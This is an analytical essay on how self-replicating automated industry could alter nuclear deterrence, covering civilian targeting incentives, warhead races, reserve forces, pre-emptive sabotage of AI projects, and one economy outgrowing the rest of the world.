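If factories can rebuild themselves after a nuclear strike, a retaliator can aim at people, who can't be replaced that way. Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, describes a similar incentive to attack civilians in conventional wars fought by machines. An army can take land without the owner's consent, but a state that wants another government to change its policy has to make refusal painful. Losing machines isn't very painful, because the loser can build more. Gartzke argues that when there are no soldiers on the battlefield, a side that wants to cause pain has to target people elsewhere, so automation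 weakens the restraints on attacking civilians.

He also considers robot factories. A winner would want to destroy them, because an enemy that can re-arm will soon undo the victory. If robots also staffed the factories, the winner might not have to kill anyone. But an enemy "shorn of even its future robots" could still refuse to give in.

Ferguson (2025), a US Army major, reaches much the same conclusion in *Ghost in the Machine*, an article in the Texas National Security Review. He expects killing people to remain the aim of war because human suffering has the greatest effect on political will. He adds that an enemy that can't reach the machines attacking it will go after the people behind them, including engineers and factory workers. In July 2024, American and German intelligence agencies foiled a Russian plot to kill the head of a German arms company that supplied Ukraine. A fully automated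 industry has few such people, so the remaining target is the general population.

The historical evidence for this is mixed. Gartzke's main example is the Second World War, when Britain and the United States planned to bomb precisely and ended up burning cities. They did so largely because their bombers couldn't hit factories, which is a different problem from factories growing back. He also attributes Japan's surrender to the atomic bombs alone, although the Soviet Union declared war on Japan in the same week. Ferguson cites the massacres at My Lai and Haditha, where American soldiers who couldn't find their enemy killed civilians, but those soldiers acted more out of anger than strategy.

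Nuclear deterrence needs less evidence than this, because the threat has always included cities. The retaliator only has to aim a larger share of its warheads at them. Suppose it can land 600 warheads, half on industry and half on cities, and the leader it wants to deter at first minds each hit equally. If regrowth cuts the loss from each industrial hit to a fifth, the total loss falls to 60% of what it was. Aiming all 600 at cities would bring it back to 100% if the additional 300 did as much harm as the original 300. They would probably do less, because the retaliator was already aiming at the largest cities. If they did half as much, the total would be 75%.

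Once the leader has moved its factories away from its cities, a rival can no longer threaten both with one warhead. Dispersal could therefore push the rival towards plans that kill more people.

Aiming at people could also make the rival's threats harder to believe. A state that can answer a limited provocation by destroying a few remote factories has a response short of mass killing. If those factories can soon be rebuilt, that response is much weaker. The leader may doubt that the rival would destroy cities over a disputed island, especially if the leader could destroy the rival's cities in return. In the formula for deterrence, aiming at people raises d but may lower p, so it works better against an invasion than against a series of small demands.

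### Adding warheads

A retaliator could also build more warheads. Strategists judge this sort of race by its cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of adding a weapon with what the other side must spend to counter it. Govind Pimpale's article in AI Frontiers gives an example from missile defence. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten dollars for every dollar spent on missiles. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile still cost $1 million, the advantage would switch to the defender.

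That is a hundredfold cut. The article forecasts a tenfold cut, which would only make the interceptor as cheap as the missile. Even tenfold is a lot to expect from automating office work. At the two launch companies whose accounts Pimpale examines, research and administration make up about 50% to 70% of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three, and the rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper manufacturing and parts. Some parts could become much cheaper. For example, a star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware. The forecast also leaves out robots, which a leader with automated industry would have.

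The same ratio can compare factories with warheads. Take the earlier case of 10,000 equal sites and 1,500 warheads, in which the leader loses 15% of its industry. If the retaliator adds one warhead, the leader needs about seven more sites to keep the loss at 15%, an increase of one part in 1,500. Suppose it gets them by splitting existing plants. By the chemical engineers' rule of thumb, the cost of a given capacity rises with the number of plants to the power of 0.4. If a quarter of the leader's $34 trillion of capital follows that rule, the additional cost is about

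0.4 × 0.25 × (1/1,500) × $34 trillion ≈ $2.3 billion.

A new American land-based missile costs very roughly $200 million, so the retaliator would have an advantage of about eleven to one.

A leader whose industry is growing fast is in a much better position, because it is building plants anyway and can put each one at a new site. If the number of sites doubles every year, the retaliator has to double its warheads every year to threaten the same share of them, which a country with ordinary industry could hardly do. Starting from 1,500 warheads, it would need 12,000 after three years, more than the combined stockpiles of all nine nuclear-armed states today.

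The leader's advantage has a limit, though. If each warhead's blast covers 50 square kilometres, the United States has room for about 180,000 sites before new ones start to share a blast area with old ones. An industry that began with 10,000 sites would reach that limit after a little over four doublings.

More importantly, the leader's population doesn't double every year. A rival that aims its additional warheads at cities has no more people to target than before, and the leader has to respond with shelters or interceptors instead of new factories. More warheads can therefore restore the threat to people long after they have stopped restoring the threat to industry.

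Sam Winter-Levy warned in his interview with 80,000 Hours that a race to build larger arsenals would be expensive and make the two sides more hostile. It would also make accidents more likely, for instance if a state let more junior officers launch weapons because it feared losing contact with them.

### Holding some back

A retaliator doesn't have to fire everything at once. It could keep part of its arsenal and threaten whatever the leader rebuilds.

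Splitting a strike into two rounds does no more physical damage to an evenly spread industry than firing everything at once. If 1,500 warheads hit 10,000 equal sites and the industry doubles every year, the industry regrows in about 12 weeks. If the retaliator fires 750, waits until the leader has recovered and then fires the other 750, each round sets the leader back about six weeks, so the total is practically the same.

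Waiting is more useful if the industry has bottlenecks. Suppose only 20 plants make some essential part and the first strike destroys them all. Once the leader rebuilds them, the retaliator can threaten the same 20 again. According to Winter-Levy, a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, enough in principle to threaten all 20 plants ten times. The leader would have to spread production of the part over many more plants while still recovering, or protect the rebuilt plants far better than the originals.

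A retaliator can also bargain with the warheads it holds in reserve. If it has 200 left, it can promise not to use them in exchange for peace, which it could not do if it had fired everything. The leader has to consider the threat to its surviving people, as well as its factories, when it decides whether to go on fighting.

This works well against factories only if they regrow quickly. Submarines can stay hidden for months, but an industry that loses 90% of its capital and doubles every year needs more than three years to recover. The retaliator would have to keep its submarines supplied and hidden from the leader's searches all that time, probably with its own ports in ruins. If the leader regrew within weeks, a submarine could still be at sea when the new factories opened, so a faster recovery would also be easier for the retaliator to threaten.

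The retaliator's orders also have to last. Each British missile submarine carries a sealed letter from the prime minister, known as the letter of last resort, which the commander opens if the country appears to have been destroyed. The letter can contain an order to retaliate, but bargaining over rebuilt factories requires a surviving government that can still reach its submarines.

### Acting before the factories spread

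The leader is most exposed before it has finished dispersing, so a rival has a reason to act early. A rising state may agree to reasonable terms today, but it can't bind itself to honour them once it is stronger, so its rival may prefer to fight now. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and Gartzke lists it among the standard explanations of war.

The best-known plan for acting early concerns AI rather than factories. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI has its project sabotaged by its rivals. They could start with spying and covert sabotage and, if those failed, move on to overt cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres. In theory, no state would make the attempt because every state would know this.

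Hendrycks and colleagues want states to build large data centres far from cities, a principle they call "city avoidance". An attack on a remote data centre would kill few people, so it would be easier to order and less likely to lead to a nuclear war. For the same reason, putting robot factories in a desert, away from people, would make a limited attack on them more tempting.

A remote industry may still be concentrated in a few places. Sabotage can work while the leader's AI depends on a few very large buildings, but it would work poorly against 10,000 factories. The AI Frontiers article lists disrupting the supply chain, corrupting training data and sabotaging training runs among a lagging state's options, but says they work only early, because once the lead is big enough, the powerful AIs already exist. Chip plants would remain vulnerable for longer.

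In the longer version of his argument, Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient lead in AI would need two to five years to gain the ability to disarm its rivals. Spreading out industry could take about as long, since an industry that doubles every year needs two years to put three-quarters of its capital in new places. Winter-Levy argues that visible building of this kind gives other states time to respond, whereas they might never notice a sudden improvement in how a rival analyses its intelligence.

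*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) explains why a rival might risk attacking a nuclear power. The rival would expect full nuclear retaliation to be as bad as losing the race, but it might judge that a limited cyber or conventional attack would lead only to a limited war. It could then prefer some risk of escalation to permanent insecurity. The paper gives three exceptions: the rival doesn't understand what is at stake, the project stays secret, or the rival believes it can win the race itself.

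Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They think this requires a sudden leap in capability, since other states could match or interrupt a gradual one. An industry that doubles every year falls between sudden and gradual, so a rival has time to respond but little time to debate how.

The leader has nuclear weapons too, and these should deter the rival from attacking early, just as the rival's weapons deter the leader. Winter-Levy also thinks governments know what a nuclear war would look like, but have little idea what losing a race for AGI would be like, or whether it would be so bad. A government this uncertain may well keep postponing the decision to attack until it is too late.

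A treaty would be safer for both sides. The AI Frontiers article argues that the leading state is unlikely to sign one, because only the state that is behind would gain. But a leading state that expected sabotage during the two years before its factories were safe would also gain something, and might accept a slower or more open build-up if its rival agreed not to interfere.

### Automating its own industry

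A rival could also build self-replicating industry. If its industry doubles as fast as the leader's, it can produce new warheads as fast as the leader produces new sites, and the share of the leader's industry that it threatens stays the same. It would also have to expand its production of plutonium or enriched uranium for the warheads. Its factories would become harder to destroy, and it could build more decoys and launchers.

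Only some states could reply this way. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* expects China to succeed if the United States leads. China has its own AI companies, so it could automate its industry and improve its nuclear forces at least enough to make an American first strike too uncertain. That would give it time for further improvements, which would give it more time. According to the essay, Russia has almost no ability to compete in AI unless another country supplies it with chips and models, and the smaller nuclear powers are weaker still because they have fewer warheads and rely more on other countries.

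The technology might spread without anyone planning it. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, supposes that the United States develops AGI first. American companies would have an enormous supply of cheap cognitive labour, but most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials would be in other countries. An American AI could make the most money by telling workers in, say, Germany how to use German machines to build robots. Most self-replicating robots might then be built outside the United States, where each generation would build the next.

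Factories that the leader owns abroad would survive an attack on its own territory, and the leader could still use them if the foreign government let it keep them. But putting factories abroad also means that neutral countries would have robot industries of their own after the war, and a retaliator might obtain the technology from one of them.

If both sides automate, each could rebuild its factories but not replace its people. They would be left threatening each other's populations, much as the superpowers did in the Cold War. That threat could still prevent a deliberate nuclear war, but it might do less to prevent smaller wars, since Gartzke expects wars between machines to be more frequent and less decisive.

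### Resolve and uncertainty

Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani doubt that the leader's advantage would be worth much while the rival can retaliate. In the interview Rodriguez recorded in November 2025, Winter-Levy said that contests between nuclear powers depend less on the balance of power than on a "balance of nerves", meaning which side cares more about the outcome and will run a higher risk of nuclear war. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's output, yet neither richer side can dictate terms on anything the other considers vital.

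Lalwani and Winter-Levy's second reason is uncertainty. An AI system might report that it had found every Chinese nuclear weapon, but the president would have to trust that it had identified every decoy, and nobody could test a disarming strike in advance. They also expect armed forces to adopt new technology more slowly than laboratories invent it. Leaders may choose not to attack even when they have the means. The United States had nuclear weapons for several years before the Soviet Union did, and didn't use that advantage to attack it.

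Most of this, including the doubt about finding submarines, concerns only how many warheads would arrive. But the leader would face a similar doubt about regrowth. It would have to believe that its supply chains had no hidden gap and that its factories would restart amid the ruins. It could test some of that by cutting off a region from outside supplies, which is more than it could do for a disarming strike, but it couldn't reproduce the conditions of a nuclear war.

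Regrowth has more effect on nerve. A leader that expects to lose less will run a greater risk, and its rival will know this. How much less depends on a dispute that Winter-Levy describes among nuclear strategists:

- One school, dominant among academics, holds that limiting the damage is pointless unless it is almost total. If AI helped the United States to destroy 90% of Russia's or China's weapons, the remaining 10% would still be devastating.
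- The other school, closer to long-standing American policy, sees a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. On this view, even an imperfect defence makes a country's threats more believable.

Robot industry fits the second school's idea of limiting damage. On the first school's view, restoring a country's steel output within a year would do little to make up for the loss of its cities.

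North Korea shows that a country can be extremely poor and still be very hard to coerce. The comparison isn't perfect, because nuclear weapons aren't the only reason others leave North Korea alone. It can also hit Seoul with ordinary artillery, and it has China for a neighbour.

Goldstein and Salib argue that even if deterrence holds, the winner of the AI race would gain a great deal in proxy wars, because no state can believably threaten nuclear war over a conflict far from its own territory. A United States that lost the race might be unable to resist Chinese expansion in the South China Sea but could still deter an invasion of its homeland. The leader could make gains in distant conflicts without being able to regrow its industry after a nuclear attack. That ability would matter for demands more likely to provoke nuclear retaliation, because the leader might press one it would otherwise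 consider too dangerous. If regrowth seemed likely to defeat deterrence altogether, rivals might respond by letting commanders launch on their own authority, automating retaliation or firing on warning of an attack.

### Does deterrence only buy time?

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* is less reassuring. It predicts that nuclear weapons will protect a state for a while, giving it time to develop its own AI and improve its forces. If it can't do so, advanced technology and economic decline will eventually leave it powerless. The essay cites the Soviet Union, which collapsed partly because of the cost of an arms race with a richer rival that never defeated it in war.

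That example supports only half the claim. Economic pressure may have helped bring down the Soviet government, but Russia kept its nuclear weapons, and 35 years later the United States still can't tell it what to do. So a state can lose its influence abroad, and even its political system, without coming under a rival's control.

This slow route to dominance depends on the leader growing while its rival doesn't, and on keeping each step too small to provoke a war. Regrowth isn't needed here either, because nobody fires a nuclear weapon.

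### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Davidson takes that idea furthest, asking whether a leading country could come to produce almost all the world's output without attacking anybody. When machines do the work, including research, more output buys more machines, and growth may speed up as an economy gets bigger. A larger economy would then grow faster than smaller ones and increase its share of world output, whereas shares would stay the same if every economy grew at the same percentage rate.

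The simplest formula for this, which Davidson uses, is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is an economy's size at the start and k sets the pace. Suppose the leader begins with 60 units and everyone else together has 40, with no trade between them and k equal to 0.01 a year. After one year the leader has 150 units and the rest have 67. After 18 months it has 600 and they have 100, so its share has risen from 60% to 86%. Soon afterwards the formula gives an infinite economy, so it can describe only a period of acceleration.

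The leader must start with more than half of the world's output, or the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States now produces about a quarter. Davidson thinks a large lead in AI could take it past half, noting that the industrial revolution multiplied Britain's share by eight. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half. Keeping the technology from spreading would be harder. The government would have to stop its companies from selling many of their best products abroad, and foreigners could reverse-engineer whatever they did buy. Davidson concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort.

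Davidson deliberately leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the build-up. A nuclear-armed rival could threaten to, but peaceful growth gives it no obvious moment to carry out the threat. It would have to start a nuclear war over the number of factories the leading country had built. The threat is weak because p is low, however large d may be, so the leading country doesn't need to be able to regrow anything. The rival's best replies would be to copy the technology or to sabotage the build-up early.

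A leader that can win this way also has a strong reason to avoid war. If a strike at the start cut its 60 units to 6 and left the others with their 40, the formula gives the others 200 units after two years and the leader only 6.8. Backups would make actual regrowth faster than that, but as long as growth depends on size, every factory the leader loses also slows its rebuilding.
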